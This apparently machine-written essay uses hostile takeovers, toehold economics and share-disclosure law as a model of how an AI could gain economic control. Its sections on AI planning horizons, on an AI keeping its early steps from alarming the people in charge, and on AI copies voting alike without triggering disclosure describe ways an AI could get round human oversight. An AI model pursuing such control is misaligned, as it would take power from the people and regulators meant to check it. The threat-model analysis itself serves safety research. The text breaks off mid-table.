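# Hostile corporate takeovers as models of how an AI might acquire economic control step by step

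## How control of a company changes hands against the board's wishes

A hostile takeover is an attempt to gain control of a company against the wishes of its board of directors. The bidder is usually another company or an investment fund, and the company it wants to control is the target. Corporate control is the power to choose a company's directors and, through them, its managers and policy. Public rules set what bidders must disclose, how long an offer must stay open and whose consent they need.

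These contests are also a possible model for research in AI safety, the study of how to keep AI systems from causing serious harm. Some researchers fear an AI takeover, in which AI systems hold decisive power that people can no longer take back. This could happen through the economy, with AI systems gaining control of firms and resources step by step. Nobody has observed this, but many hostile corporate takeovers are on record, including the moves and delays involved and who was able to stop them.

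### Shares, votes and directors

A share is a portion of the ownership of a company, and it normally carries a vote. In Delaware, the legal home of most large American companies, each share has one vote by default under Delaware Code's *Voting rights of stockholders; proxies; limitations* (2024), but a company's charter, its founding document, can give shares more votes or fewer. Shareholders use these votes chiefly to elect directors, and they also vote on a few large matters such as mergers. The authority to manage the company belongs to the board, not to the shareholders, according to both Open Casebook, a collection of legal teaching texts, and Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law*. In practice, the board also picks the chief executive and the other senior officers.

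A board acts by majority vote. If all twelve members of a board are present, seven can normally dismiss the chief executive, accept an offer for the company or lift a defence against one. The bidder's immediate aim is therefore a majority of the seats, and it wants shares because they carry the votes that elect directors.

Owning most of a company's shares usually leads to a majority of the board seats, but not always immediately. Delaware lets the holders of a majority of the voting shares remove directors without giving a reason. The main exception is the staggered board, where shareholders elect only some of the directors each year and normally need cause to remove one early. A bidder with 51% of the votes can then still face directors it did not choose, and it needs their cooperation for some major transactions. The State of Delaware's *The Delaware Way* explains that these require approval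 from both the board and the shareholders.

A challenger can also win the board seats with much less than half the shares. Under Delaware's default voting rules, which FindLaw reproduces, a meeting is valid if holders of a majority of the shares take part, and the candidates with the most votes win. If holders of 60% of the shares vote in a contest between two slates, a little over 30% of all shares is enough to win. Low turnout is common because a small holder's vote rarely changes the result, and according to Open Casebook, this apathy is stronger in companies than in national politics. But the sitting directors control the voting process, and the company pays for their campaign.

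### The usual sequence of a hostile bid

Few bids go through every step below in order. The main example is Paramount Skydance's purchase of Warner Bros. Discovery, which owns HBO, CNN and the Warner film studio. David Ellison runs Paramount Skydance, a rival media group.

An executive at one firm normally begins by privately approaching a counterpart at the other, and both keep quiet to avoid moving the share price, according to FINRA's *How Mergers and Acquisitions Impact Investors*, a guide from the body that oversees American brokers. Paramount made its first offer for Warner, $19 a share, on 14 September 2025. Warner rejected it within days, and then rejected $22. Offers of $25.50 in November and $30 in early December also failed, and Warner signed a merger agreement with Netflix instead. These dates and prices come from a chronology that Paramount filed with the US securities regulator,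 summarised in Lichtenberg (2025), *Paramount rips Warner’s sale ‘process’ as it reveals 2-year-long pursuit*. Paramount had a grievance, which may have coloured its account, but the prices are easy to check.

A hostile bidder will often buy a first stake in the target, called a toehold, on the open market before announcing a bid, which FINRA describes as the general practice. Mike Ashley's Frasers Group, for example, was already the largest shareholder in the German fashion company Hugo Boss when it bid €2.7 billion for the company. Hugo Boss called the offer inadequate and urged the other shareholders to reject it, as The Irish Times reported in *Hugo Boss urges shareholders to reject Mike Ashley’s €2.7bn takeover bid* (2026).

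If the board refuses a deal, the bidder can make a tender offer, a public offer to buy shares directly from shareholders at a set price within a set period. In the US that period is at least 20 business days, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie's *Takeover Tactics*. Paramount launched its tender offer on 8 December 2025, at $30 a share in cash.

A bidder gives shareholders a reason to sell by offering a control premium, the amount by which the bid exceeds the shares' earlier market price. The size of the premium depends on which earlier price is used. Warner's shares closed at $12.54 before rumours of a bid spread, so Paramount's bid of $30 a share carried a premium of $17.46, or 139%. The premium was only 54% over the $19.46 that the shares had reached by 15 September. The first figure is the better measure because the later price already included part of the premium that traders expected.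 A premium of 139% is very large by the standards of most bids, and competition from Netflix helped raise it.

The target's board must then tell shareholders its position on the offer within 10 business days of the offer's start. Warner's board took seven, unanimously rejecting the bid on 17 December and accusing Paramount of misleading shareholders about who was backing the financing, as Lichtenberg (2025) reported in *Warner Bros. shareholders were ‘consistently misled’ by Paramount*. David Ellison's father Larry, the co-founder of Oracle, then personally guaranteed $40.4 billion. The board refused again on 7 January because it still doubted that Paramount could complete what would be the largest debt-funded buyout in history, according to Bloomberg's *Warner Bros. Rejects Latest Paramount Bid, Favoring Netflix* (2026). Neither refusal stopped the tender offer, because each shareholder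 decides whether to sell.

Besides arguing against a bid, a board can adopt a poison pill, a plan that lets every shareholder except the bidder buy new shares at a discount once the bidder's stake passes a set level. It can also find a white knight, a buyer it prefers. Netflix was Warner's white knight, agreeing to buy most of the company at $27.75 a share. The signed agreement was itself an obstacle to other bidders. Warner would have to pay a $2.8 billion fee to leave it, and Netflix had the right to match any competing offer, as Shaw (2025) reported in *Warner Bros.’ bidders brace for a fight that will last months*.

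At this point the bidder has to change either the board or the price. Kevin Mayer, a former dealmaker at Disney, thought that taking the same rejected deal to shareholders "probably doesn't win it" and expected the price to rise by another $5 or $10 billion. Paramount won with a smaller increase. On 24 February 2026 Warner disclosed that Paramount had raised its offer by one dollar, to $31 a share (Grantham-Philips, *Paramount has raised its takeover offer to $31 per share*, 2026). Paramount also agreed to pay the $2.8 billion fee. Warner's board declared the new offer superior and Netflix declined to match it. The winning bid had a headline value of $111 billion including debt, up from $108 billion in December (Bloomberg, *Paramount Beats Netflix in Months-Long Fight for Warner Bros*, 2026). The bid stopped being hostile once the board agreed to it.

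Regulators review the deal next, and they can oppose it even if the board and the bidder have agreed. Warner's shareholders approved the merger two months after the board had recommended it, Good Morning America reported, and the US Justice Department cleared it in June. Twelve states sued to block it in July. They settled in September, and a federal judge approved the terms on 30 September, as Grantham-Philips (2026) reported in *Judge approves Paramount's settlement with states over Warner buyout*. Some of the terms limit how Paramount can use its control. It must negotiate cable deals for the Paramount and Warner channels separately for five years, and it must release at least 30 films a year in cinemas. Paramount had also promised Warner's shareholders 25 cents a share for each quarter of delay after 30 September. Its December bid implied roughly 2.6 billion shares, so a quarter's delay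 would have cost about $650 million. If regulators had blocked the deal, Paramount would have owed a $7 billion fee.

Closing is the day the bidder pays, receives the shares and puts its own people in charge. Paramount closed its takeover of Warner Bros. Discovery on 6 October 2026, nearly thirteen months after its first private offer and seven months after the board gave in. The merged company took the name Skydance, with Ellison at its head, as Grantham-Philips (2026) reported in *Paramount completes its takeover of Warner Bros to become one Hollywood giant*. Fischer (2026) reported in *Paramount closes historic $110B deal for Warner Bros. Discovery to create Skydance* that Paramount had raised $52 billion in new debt to complete the deal.

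### Buying shares and winning votes

A bidder can fill a board with its own candidates by buying enough shares to elect them or by persuading other shareholders to vote for them. The second method is called a proxy fight, a campaign to win other shareholders' votes, usually to replace directors. A proxy is the authority to cast someone else's vote. A proxy fight costs far less than buying the company, but the bidder has to wait for a shareholder meeting, and shareholders can change their minds.

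Bidders often offer to buy shares and campaign for board seats at the same time, because each makes the other more likely to succeed. A poison pill can make further buying ruinous, but newly elected directors can cancel the pill and sign a merger. A cash offer also helps the campaign, since shareholders know what they would get for their votes. On 12 January 2026, while its $30 offer was still open, Paramount announced that it would nominate its own directors at Warner's next annual meeting. It also sued in Delaware for more details of the Netflix deal, Fortune (2026) reported. Warner's board gave way before the election. It is hard to tell from outside how much the threat of a vote contributed, though Bloomberg's account of the final week is mostly about money.

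### Why compare this with an AI takeover

In this comparison, economic control means the power to decide how a large share of an economy's firms and resources is used. *AI Deception* (2023), a survey of how AI systems mislead people, describes a future in which AI systems actually control most resources and the humans nominally in charge become figureheads. Economic control alone falls short of AI takeover. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on legal liability for AI agents, considers a future in which AIs control much of the economy while humans still vote, elect representatives and regulate. People who keep those powers might be able to take the economy back.

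Hostile takeovers are attractive as a model because they can be checked. Anyone can look up when Paramount made each offer, how Warner's board answered and when control passed, then examine what happened between those dates and whether a faster or cleverer bidder could have shortened the gaps. Accounts of AI takeover can't be checked this way because the events in them haven't happened. A hostile takeover also includes an opponent who responds. A plan that treated Warner's board as a fixed obstacle would have failed in December, when the board produced another buyer.

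The dates matter because an agent's planning horizon, which is how far ahead it lets future results guide what it does now, affects whether it would attempt a takeover. Suppose an AI system that gives weight only to results in the next 30 days had been in Paramount's place in September 2025. The results within that period would have been a refusal, some expense and no board seats. Control, and whatever the system wanted control for, would have been more than a year away, so the system would have given them no weight and had little reason to start. It might still have taken some of the same steps for other reasons. Warner's shares gained 130% between September and late February, so an early buyer would have profited without any interest in control. But if gaining control takes months or years, an AI that sets out to gain it has to care about results that far off.

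All of this is an analogy, and no published work appears to apply the timelines of corporate takeovers directly to AI. The closest is *Human Indignity* (2018), which warns of immensely rich companies controlled by AI with humans as figureheads. It discusses what such companies could do, but not how long they would need to take over another company against its board's will.

Hostile takeovers may be a poor model for how an AI would gain control of a company. Delaware requires every director to be a natural person, so an AI would need humans to sit in any board seats it won. It might also never have to fight for those seats. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) points to the ordinary incentive to hand decisions to AI because doing so cuts costs and wins market share. *Takeover Not Required*, an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that superintelligent systems are likely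 to end up in control of important parts of the economy without any hostile act. If that is right, the hostile bid is a model only for cases where someone with the power to refuse an AI control does refuse.

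## Buying a first stake before the bid

The most obvious reason for a bidder to buy a toehold, or first stake, is to save money. Suppose a company has a million shares trading at $100 each, and a bidder plans to offer $140. Each share it buys beforehand at $100 saves it $40, so a 10% toehold saves $4 million. A less obvious reason is that without a toehold, a hostile bid may lose money no matter how much the bidder would improve the company.

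### Why small shareholders hold out

Grossman and Hart (1980), in *Takeover Bids, the Free-Rider Problem, and the Theory of the Corporation*, argued that a badly run company with thousands of small shareholders is hard to take over at a profit, although many people assume that anyone could buy it cheaply, run it better and keep the difference.

Suppose shares in the company above will be worth $140 once the bidder is in control, and the bidder offers $120. If everyone accepted, everyone would be $20 a share better off. But someone who owns 50 of the million shares has no real influence on whether the bid succeeds. If they expect it to succeed, they will keep shares that will soon be worth $140 rather than sell them for $120. The other shareholders reason the same way, too few sell, and the bid fails. To get the shares, the bidder has to offer $140, which gives the sellers the whole improvement.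 The bidder then breaks even on the shares and loses what it spent on lawyers, bankers and loans. Economists call this the free-rider problem, because shareholders benefit from the bidder's work without paying for any of it.

Grossman and Hart's remedy was a company charter that would let a successful bidder withhold some of the improvement from shareholders who held out. Holding out would then be worth less, so a lower offer could succeed.

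The argument is weaker if shareholders are unsure how the bid will end. Suppose the bidder promises to buy every share offered at $120, whether or not it gains control, and shareholders think it has an even chance of gaining control. A share they keep will be worth $140 if the bid succeeds and $100 if it fails, which averages $120, so they have no reason to hold out. *Takeover Bids below the Expected Value of Minority Shares* makes the general case that Grossman and Hart's result does not always hold when the outcome is uncertain. *To The Raider Goes The Surplus?* (Holmstrom and Nalebuff, 1992) showed that a bidder may also keep a significant part of the gain if some shareholders own large blocks and can sell part of them.

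Still, the gains in real takeovers seem to be split much as the free-rider argument would suggest. In their research survey *Takeovers*, Burkart and Panunzi (2008) report that shareholders of American targets typically gain 15% to 30% when a bid is announced, while the bidders' shares change by between -5% and +5%. This is weak support for the argument, because competition between bidders or managers who overpay would produce the same split.

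The free-rider problem mainly affects hostile bidders, because a bidder can avoid it if the target's board agrees to a merger. Once shareholders approve a merger, it binds all of them, including those who voted against it, so nobody can hold out for more.

### How a first stake pays for the bid

*Large Shareholders and Corporate Control* (Shleifer and Vishny, 1986) offered a partial solution. A bidder that must pay full value for every share it buys in the offer can still profit on the shares it already owns.

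Let α be the fraction of the target in the toehold, q the earlier share price at which the bidder bought it, v the value of a share under new control, and c the cost of the bid divided by the number of shares outstanding. The bidder pays v for all the other shares and makes nothing on them. It gains v − q on each share in its toehold. Its profit per outstanding share is therefore

α(v − q) − c

and the bid at least breaks even if

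α ≥ c / (v − q).

With q = $100, v = $140 and c = $2, the bidder needs a toehold of 2/40, or 5%. In the million-share company, the bid costs $2 million, which equals the bidder's total gain on 50,000 shares that each rise by $40.

The bidder makes no profit on the shares it buys after the toehold, so the condition doesn't depend on how many it buys. The required toehold depends most on how much better the bidder can run the company. If it could raise the value only to $110, it would need a 20% toehold to cover the same costs. The price of the toehold also matters. If the bidder's own buying pushed the average price up to $110, the required stake would rise from 5% to 6.7%.

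But a larger improvement does not always mean a larger profit. *Activism and Takeovers* (Burkart and Lee, 2019) gives an example in which an investor with a 10% stake can raise a company's value by 100 at a personal cost of 7, or by 200 at a cost of 20. A bidder that has bought a majority would choose the bigger project because it would own most of the extra value. The other shareholders foresee this and will not sell unless the price includes the full 200. The bidder therefore gains only 20, on its original 10%, and its costs of 20 leave it with no profit. If the investor instead keeps its 10% and wins control by persuading other shareholders to back it, it would choose the smaller project and earn 10 − 7 = 3, minus the cost of the campaign. So buying control can be less profitable than campaigning for it, even when the takeover would have created almost twice as much value after costs.

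### Bidding against a rival

The discussion so far has assumed a single bidder. A toehold helps in another way when a second bidder appears. In *Toeholds and Takeovers*, Bulow, Huang and Klemperer (1998) attribute this benefit to the toehold's owner being both a buyer and a seller. Each price the owner offers is a bid for the shares it lacks and an asking price for the shares it has. If the rival bids higher, the owner can sell its shares to the rival at that price.

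In *Merger Negotiations and the Toehold Puzzle*, Betton, Eckbo and Thorburn (2008) work out how high a bidder with a toehold should go in a simple auction with two bidders, each of whom knows only its own valuation of the target. Suppose each valuation is equally likely to fall anywhere from $100 to $200 a share, and the winner pays the price at which the loser stops. A bidder without a toehold should stop at its own valuation. A bidder that already owns a fraction α of the target should stop (v + α)/(1 + α) of the way from $100 to $200, where v is its valuation on the same scale. If it values the target at $140 a share and owns 10% of it, it should stop 0.5/1.1 of the way, at about $145.

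A bidder that goes past $140 risks overpaying slightly for 90% of the shares, but there is a better than even chance that the rival will go higher still and pay more for the 10% the bidder already owns. With no costs and no resistance from the board, the toehold raises the bidder's expected profit from $8 to about $11.40 per outstanding share, including about $2.50 from auctions it loses.

This effect is fairly modest, but Bulow and colleagues argue that it becomes much larger when the target is worth roughly the same to both bidders and neither knows exactly how much. Those conditions fit two investment funds better than two companies in the same trade. The winner of such an auction tends to be whoever overestimated the value most, which is known as the winner's curse, so careful bidders bid less. A rival facing a toehold has to be more careful still, because the toehold gives its owner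 a reason to keep bidding, and an owner who drops out anyway has probably seen something bad about the target. The rival's caution makes it safer for the toehold's owner to bid high, which gives the rival even more reason for caution.

In the pure form of this model, each bidder's chance of winning is proportional to its toehold, even if both toeholds are tiny. A bidder with 2% would beat one with 1% two times out of three. Bulow and colleagues call results like this quantitatively implausible and stand by only the direction of the effect. The American data that Betton and colleagues collected are consistent with that direction, since first bidders with larger toeholds paid lower premiums and won more often.

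Selling a toehold to a winning rival can be very profitable. Suppose a losing bidder for Warner Bros. Discovery had bought 5% of the company, about 130 million shares, at the pre-rumour price of $12.54, and then sold them to Paramount at $31. It would have made about $2.4 billion, although buying so many shares would have pushed up the price. Bidders don't always get this chance. Rosser and Canil's *Toeholds and Bid Timing* examined 88 Australian toeholds bought between 1989 and 2000 and found that 27% of the owners eventually sold, mostly to a rival bidder. In the American data, a rival won only 4% of all contests and 16% of the hostile ones.

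### The toehold puzzle

Most bidders don't buy a toehold first, although these arguments imply that nearly every bidder should, and FINRA's guide for investors describes it as the general practice. Betton and colleagues collected data on about 15,000 attempts to gain control of listed American companies between 1973 and 2002. They counted bids for the same target within six months of each other as one contest, which left 10,806 contests, and checked how much of the target the first bidder in each already owned when it announced its bid.

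| Contests | First bidder had a toehold | Average toehold, where there was one | First bidder won |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 13% | 20% | 67% |
| 1973–1989 | 22% | 19% | 59% |
| 1990–2002 | 7% | 22% | 71% |
| Board friendly | 11% | 22% | 68% |
| Board hostile | 50% | 11% | 34% |

Seven out of eight bidders owned no shares in the target before bidding, even though premiums averaged about 45% and a first stake, or toehold, could have saved them a lot of money. This is the toehold puzzle. Bidders who did have a toehold usually had a large one. The count may miss some toeholds, because it includes a zero wherever the sources listed no stake, but that could hardly explain why so many bidders had none.

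Only 3% of all bidders bought shares in the six months before the bid, when they would have been planning it in detail. Among the toehold owners whose purchases the researchers could date, 91% already held shares before then. Some of them must have been preparing a takeover all that time. Others probably held the shares for another reason and decided to bid later. The purchase dates don't show which owners belong to which group.

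### Why a toehold can cost the bidder a friendly deal

Betton and colleagues explain the puzzle by how the target's managers react. In their model, the bidder first proposes a merger to these managers privately. The managers care about the price shareholders would get, but also about keeping their own jobs. A toehold makes the bidder more likely to win any auction that follows, so it makes the managers more likely to lose those jobs.

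Managers who are moderately attached to their positions would talk to a bidder with no shares but turn away one with a toehold. The toehold makes no difference to managers who care little about their positions, who will negotiate either way, or to deeply entrenched managers, who will refuse either way.

If the target refuses, the bidder has to make a hostile offer without seeing the company's private accounts, and the target may bring in a white knight. The bidder also loses the chance of a termination fee, which a target agrees to pay if it abandons a signed merger. Like a toehold, a termination fee pays a bidder that loses to a rival. Netflix's $2.8 billion fee for losing Warner was worth about as much as a 6% toehold bought before the rumours. The fee's advantage over a toehold is that it can pay out even if nobody buys the target, the outcome in 30% of the American contests.

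When the target's managers might either accept or refuse a bid, a small toehold is the worst choice because it loses the bidder a friendly deal and earns too little to make up for that. The bidder does better with either no stake or one large enough to outweigh the cost of a refusal. Betton and colleagues estimated this break-even stake for 6,155 bidders, using the opening premium, the usual termination fee in the target's industry that year and the predicted chance that every bid would fail. It averaged 9%, but the true figure could be higher because they assumed the lowest cost of resistance their model allows.

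The bidders' behaviour fits the estimates: those with a higher break-even stake were less likely to own a toehold, and the toeholds they did own were larger. The model also accounts for the hostile bids, because a bidder that expects a refusal anyway has no friendly deal to lose by buying shares. But the 50% figure on its own does not show whether bidders bought toeholds because they expected a fight or boards fought because they saw a toehold.

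### Why toeholds became rarer

The share of bidders with a toehold fell by about two thirds between the first half of the period and the second. A decline in hostile bids may explain the drop. Almost a quarter of large American companies received a hostile bid in the 1980s, according to Burkart and Panunzi, and such bids were much less common in the 1990s. In the data of Betton and colleagues, boards opposed 10% of first bids before 1990 and 2% afterwards.

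This can explain only a small part of the fall. If eight bids in every hundred switch from hostile to friendly, and half of hostile bidders have toeholds compared with 11% of friendly ones, about three toeholds disappear, but the drop was fifteen. Most of the decline must have happened among friendly bids, where the spread of termination fees is a better explanation. These fees were rare before 1990, but by the late 1990s half of all bids had one. Bidders who enter merger talks also commonly sign a standstill agreement, a promise not to buy the target's shares in the meantime.

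Other economists think that buying a toehold reveals the bidder's plan. *Strategic Toeholds in Takeovers* (Alexandre, At and Refait-Alexandre, 2023) describes earlier models in which traders notice the purchases, guess that a bid is coming and drive up the price. This might well deter many bidders, but it is hard to reconcile with the timing. Trading in shares grew heavier over the period, which should have made purchases easier to hide. Toeholds also became more common during the 1970s, after a 1968 law required bidders to disclose more about their tender offers.

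Fear of being stuck with the shares if every bid fails and the price drops is unlikely to explain much. Betton and colleagues also tested this and found that after failed contests, the target's shares on average ended up roughly where they had started, allowing for movements in the wider market. Where the first bidder had a toehold, they ended up about 14% higher, so a bidder with a toehold was not usually left with a loss.

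Dai, Gryglewicz and Smit (2019), in *Less Popular but More Effective Toeholds in Corporate Takeovers*, think bidders have become choosier about buying toeholds. They studied 1,661 bids by listed American companies for other listed American companies between 1990 and 2014, and found toeholds in only 68, or 4%. A quarter of the bids with toeholds were hostile, against 3.6% of the rest. Bidders with toeholds did no better than others on average, but Dai and colleagues attribute this to their harder targets. After they corrected for this statistically, they found that toeholds raised the bidder's returns. Bidders that had owned toeholds before also chose better when to buy one and how large to make it. With so few cases, the size of these effects is uncertain.

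The same figures imply that toeholds are no longer the norm even in hostile bids. About 74 of the 1,661 bids were hostile, and 17 of those (23%) came with a toehold. Part of the difference from the earlier 50% comes from the sample, which leaves out private bidders, who bought toeholds more often. Toeholds are also scarce overall in more recent data. Among 20,828 deals from 2009 to 2018, Alexandre and colleagues found toeholds in 3% of those by American bidders and 8% of those by European ones. The toeholds averaged 31% of the target.

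### How an early purchase puts the board on guard

American law requires anyone who owns more than 5% of a listed company to disclose their identity and intentions. The board still cannot be sure a bid will follow, since Rosser and Canil cite an older American study in which fewer than one in ten of these filings led to a completed takeover. But boards can act before they are sure. Eldar and Kirmse treated hedge funds' access to companies' regulatory filings as a sign that a campaign might be coming. Companies under this kind of pressure were more likely to adopt poison pills designed to stop activist investors, and those that did then faced fewer campaigns than similar companies that did not.

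The board can also cancel out the advantage that a toehold gives in an auction. It can sell shares cheaply to a second bidder so that both have toeholds, an approach that Bulow and colleagues analyse. The discount costs the target money, but the extra competition can bring in more. Alternatively, the board can ask each bidder for a single sealed offer. The first bidder then cannot push up the price that its rival pays, so it loses the incentive to bid high just to sell its toehold for more.

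A bidder with a toehold can wait before bidding. If the target's shares rise in the meantime, the toehold gains value, and if they fall, the bid becomes cheaper, but a rival may bid first. In the Australian sample, 43% of bidders waited more than eight days after announcing their toehold. Only 18% of those who waited faced a competing bid, against 46% of those who bid at once, and target boards were more likely to accept their first offer. This is weak evidence that waiting makes a board more receptive, because the bidders who waited were pursuing smaller companies and the sample includes only toeholds that led to a bid, so it omits any plan that the board or a rival stopped early.

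An AI that wanted control of a company would face a similar choice if people could see its first moves. An early stake would do little extra harm to its chances if the people in charge were certain to refuse or certain to agree. It would do the most harm if they were undecided and might have handed over control in a negotiation. A small visible step could then be worse than none, because it would alarm them without giving the AI much to use against their resistance. This depends on people recognising the step as a move toward control. The law requires buyers to explain a toehold above 5%, but an AI's first steps might look like ordinary business. Toeholds can also make money whoever wins, so an AI might buy one only for the profit.

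## Ownership thresholds that force disclosure or a full bid

In most countries with large stock markets, a bidder can buy shares in secret only until its stake reaches a disclosure threshold, which is 5% in the US. Above that, it must reveal itself and its intentions. Germany, the UK and many other countries also have a mandatory bid threshold, which is 30% in Germany and the UK. A holder that crosses it must normally offer to buy all the remaining shares, which makes control more expensive.

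### What an American buyer has to reveal

Congress added Section 13(d) to the Securities Exchange Act in 1968. It applies to anyone who becomes the beneficial owner of more than 5% of a class of a listed company's voting shares. A beneficial owner is anyone who has or shares the power to vote or sell a share, whatever name appears on the register. A buyer therefore can't avoid the threshold by spreading its purchases over several companies it owns, and a fund manager who decides how to vote clients' shares counts as their beneficial owner. Shares that someone has the right to acquire within 60 days also count.

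A buyer can cross the 5% threshold without meaning to. Staff guidance from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC, 2017), which enforces the rule, describes a customer who asks a broker for up to 4.9% of a company, and a broker who buys more than 5% by mistake. The customer refuses to pay for the extra shares and tells the broker to sell them, but still has to file a report. A holder can also cross 5% without buying anything, because shares that a company buys back no longer count as outstanding. Someone with 4.9 million of a company's 100 million shares owns 5.05% of it after the company buys back three million. That holder has to report too, though usually on a shorter form.

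The full report, Schedule 13D, is due by 10 p.m. Eastern Time on the fifth business day after the trade that took the buyer past 5%. The buyer must identify itself, explain where the money came from, and list its trades in the shares over the previous 60 days. It must also disclose any contracts it has about the shares, including derivatives, whose value depends on the share price.

The target's board will probably care most about the item that states the buyer's purpose. The buyer has to disclose any plan to merge with the company, sell its major assets or change its directors, but only if the plan already exists. Buyers commonly write that they are reviewing their options and may change their minds, which is hard to disprove. If their plans or any other material facts change, they have two business days to amend the report. Buying or selling another 1% of the company counts as material.

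Holders who don't want control can file the shorter Schedule 13G, often much later. A bank, insurer or fund manager that holds the shares in the ordinary course of business has until 45 days after the end of the quarter, so one that passes 5% on 2 January need not report until 15 May. If its stake passes 10%, it must file within five business days after the end of the month in which that happens. Other passive investors can use the short form only while they own less than 20%, and they must file within five business days, the same deadline as for a buyer who wants control.

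A lot therefore depends on what counts as seeking control. Under guidance the SEC's staff issued in February 2025, a holder cannot use the short form if it calls for the sale of the company or for the election of directors the company did not nominate. A holder can tell managers what it thinks and how this might affect its vote, but it may lose the short form if it presses them to adopt a specific policy. A holder that starts to seek control has to file a Schedule 13D within five business days, and it can't vote its shares or buy more until ten days after filing. This makes it harder to build a large stake as a passive investor and then suddenly use it to seek control.

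### Buying between the trigger and the report

Until February 2024 a buyer had ten calendar days to file and could keep buying during that time. The concern was that shareholders who sold in the interval didn't know about the buyer and might accept too little. The SEC's *Modernization of Beneficial Ownership Reporting* (2023) replaced this deadline, which dated from 1968, when investors filed on paper.

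Suppose a company has a million shares, and their price will rise from $100 to $107 when a buyer reveals its stake. If the buyer acquires another 3% of the shares before filing, it saves $210,000, and the people who sold to it lose the same amount. A rise of 7% is realistic. *Hedge Fund Activism, Corporate Governance, and Firm Performance* (Brav, Jiang, Partnoy and Thomas, 2008) found that shares gained about that much, relative to the market, around the time an activist hedge fund revealed its stake.

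The case for letting the buyer keep this money is the same as the case for toeholds. If buyers must file sooner, they will have smaller stakes, and some campaigns will no longer be worth their cost. In its economic analysis, the SEC weighed this loss against the benefit to people who would otherwise sell too cheaply. It first proposed a filing deadline of five calendar days but settled on five business days, which is usually a week.

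Shortening the disclosure deadline from ten days to about seven may matter less than either side expected. *Pre-Disclosure Accumulations by Activist Investors* (Bebchuk, Brav, Jackson and Jiang, 2013) found that activist hedge funds' buying was concentrated on the day they crossed 5% and the day after. A buyer who can finish in two days loses little from the shorter deadline. The change most affects buyers who need a long time to acquire a stake without moving the price.

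Without the report, other investors might not notice the buyer. *Do Prices Reveal the Presence of Informed Trading?* (Collin-Dufresne and Fos, 2015) examines the trades that activists later listed in their Schedule 13D reports. Prices rose on the days when activists bought, but the standard measures of whether a trader has private information were lower on those days than on others. This was because the activists chose days when shares were easy to buy and often waited for sellers to come to them. The finding is evidence against one proposed explanation for why toeholds are rare, which is that traders can reliably spot a bidder from its purchases.

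All this assumes the buyer files on time. Elon Musk passed 5% of Twitter on 14 March 2022 and had to file by 24 March, but he didn't file until 4 April, when he held about 9%. Twitter's shares rose 27% that day. He first filed a Schedule 13G, the short form for passive investors, then replaced it with a Schedule 13D a day later, and he owned the whole company by the end of October.

The SEC sued Musk in January 2025 (Raw Story, *Wary judge greenlights dubious Musk-SEC deal despite 'significant misgivings'*, 2026). It argued that he had kept buying shares after the disclosure deadline at prices that were too low because nobody knew about his stake, costing the sellers at least $150 million. A federal judge ended the suit on 8 July 2026 by approving a $1.5 million settlement (Stanciuc, *Judge approves Musk’s $1.5m SEC Twitter settlement despite ‘red flags’*, 2026). There was no judgment against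 Musk personally. The judge had serious doubts about the deal but found little legal room to reject it, and wrote that its fairness was "for our citizenry to decide at the ballot box" (Washenko, *Judge approves $1.5 million SEC-Musk settlement over Twitter investment*, 2026).

If the SEC was right about the harm, Musk paid about one cent for each dollar he saved by filing late. A fine of this size would not deter a buyer who cares only about money. The fine also came more than four years after the missed deadline, too late to help shareholders who had sold. However, shareholders can also sue for their losses, so a late filer may end up paying more than the settlement with the regulator.

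### When separate holders count as one

Ten funds with 4.9% each could own almost half of a company without any of them passing 5%. To prevent this, the law treats holders who act together to buy, hold, vote or sell shares as a group, and counts their shares as one stake. Four funds that own 2% each and agree to vote out the board have 8% together and must report it. If a fund with another 3% joins them, the SEC's staff regard the group as having acquired that 3%.

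It is often hard to tell whether holders are acting together. The SEC proposed new rules on this in 2022 but dropped most of them and issued guidance instead. Shareholders can exchange views about a company, and even make joint suggestions to its board, without becoming a group. But if a fund tells others that it will soon file a Schedule 13D, hoping that they will buy before the price rises, and they do, the funds may be a group even if they signed nothing.

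On 17 November 2026 the SEC's staff issued guidance on investors who buy new shares directly from a company. These investors often negotiate the terms together, through a shared lawyer or a lead investor. The staff said that this alone does not make them a group if each decides independently whether to invest and signs for itself. The contract also must not give the investors rights against one another over the shares, or commit them to buying, voting or selling together. Any other understanding between them, including one reached through an intermediary, could still make them a group.

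So the law treats investors as a group only if they coordinate, not merely because they behave alike. That is sensible for ordinary investors, since many large funds vote alike because they have similar policies. But suppose 30 unrelated investment firms each own 1% of a company, and each lets its own copy of one AI system decide how to vote. The copies might all vote the same way without communicating, and it is unclear whether the firms would be a group. If not, 30% of the votes could be cast the same way without anyone having to file a report. The answer would be clearer if one company controlled all the copies' votes, because that company would be the beneficial owner of the entire 30%.

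Derivatives can also separate influence from ownership. A cash-settled derivative pays its holder the gain in a share's price without giving the holder the share. The bank that sells the derivative usually buys the shares to protect itself, and might later sell them to the holder. In 2022 the SEC proposed to count such derivatives as ownership if the holder wanted to influence control of the company. It dropped this proposal too, and explained how existing rules could cover some of these derivatives.

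### What happens at 30%

Because turnout is usually low, a shareholder with 30% of a company's votes can often control it. That shareholder may run the company for its own benefit, and the others didn't choose to put it in control. A mandatory bid lets them sell at a regulated price. In Germany, that price must be no lower than either the average market price over the previous three months or the highest price the bidder paid in the previous six. US federal law has no mandatory bid threshold.

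A mandatory bid can cost billions of euros. Commerzbank, one of Germany's biggest banks, had about 1.13 billion shares in early 2026, worth roughly €30 each. Someone who crossed 30% would have had to offer about €24 billion for the rest. Most holders who don't want to buy the whole company therefore stay just below the threshold.

German law exempts a holder from making a mandatory offer if it passes 30% through a voluntary offer to all shareholders. The voluntary offer must meet the same minimum price, but the bidder chooses when to make it. Because the minimum depends on past prices, the bidder can wait until it is close to the market price and make an offer that few shareholders will want. If the few who accept bring the bidder past 30%, it can then buy more shares on the open market without offering a higher price to everyone else.

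This wouldn't work in the UK. Under the Takeover Code, a voluntary offer for the whole company normally lapses unless the bidder ends up with more than half the votes, and a holder with between 30% and 50% has to make a full bid if it buys any more shares.

### How UniCredit took control of Commerzbank

UniCredit, a large Italian bank, used the German exception to take over Commerzbank. It had told the German government in 2017 that it was interested in an eventual merger, and its chief executive, Andrea Orcel, approached his counterpart at Commerzbank about a deal in early 2022. *Germany and UniCredit to talk about Commerzbank amid takeover battle*, a chronology by Sims and Za, includes both approaches. The table gives UniCredit's stake as a percentage of Commerzbank's shares, and from June 2026 it leaves out derivatives that could only pay cash.

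| Date | Owned | Offered by shareholders, not yet transferred | Derivatives | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 September 2024 | 9% | – | – | 9% |
| 23 September 2024 | 9% | – | 11.5% | about 21% |
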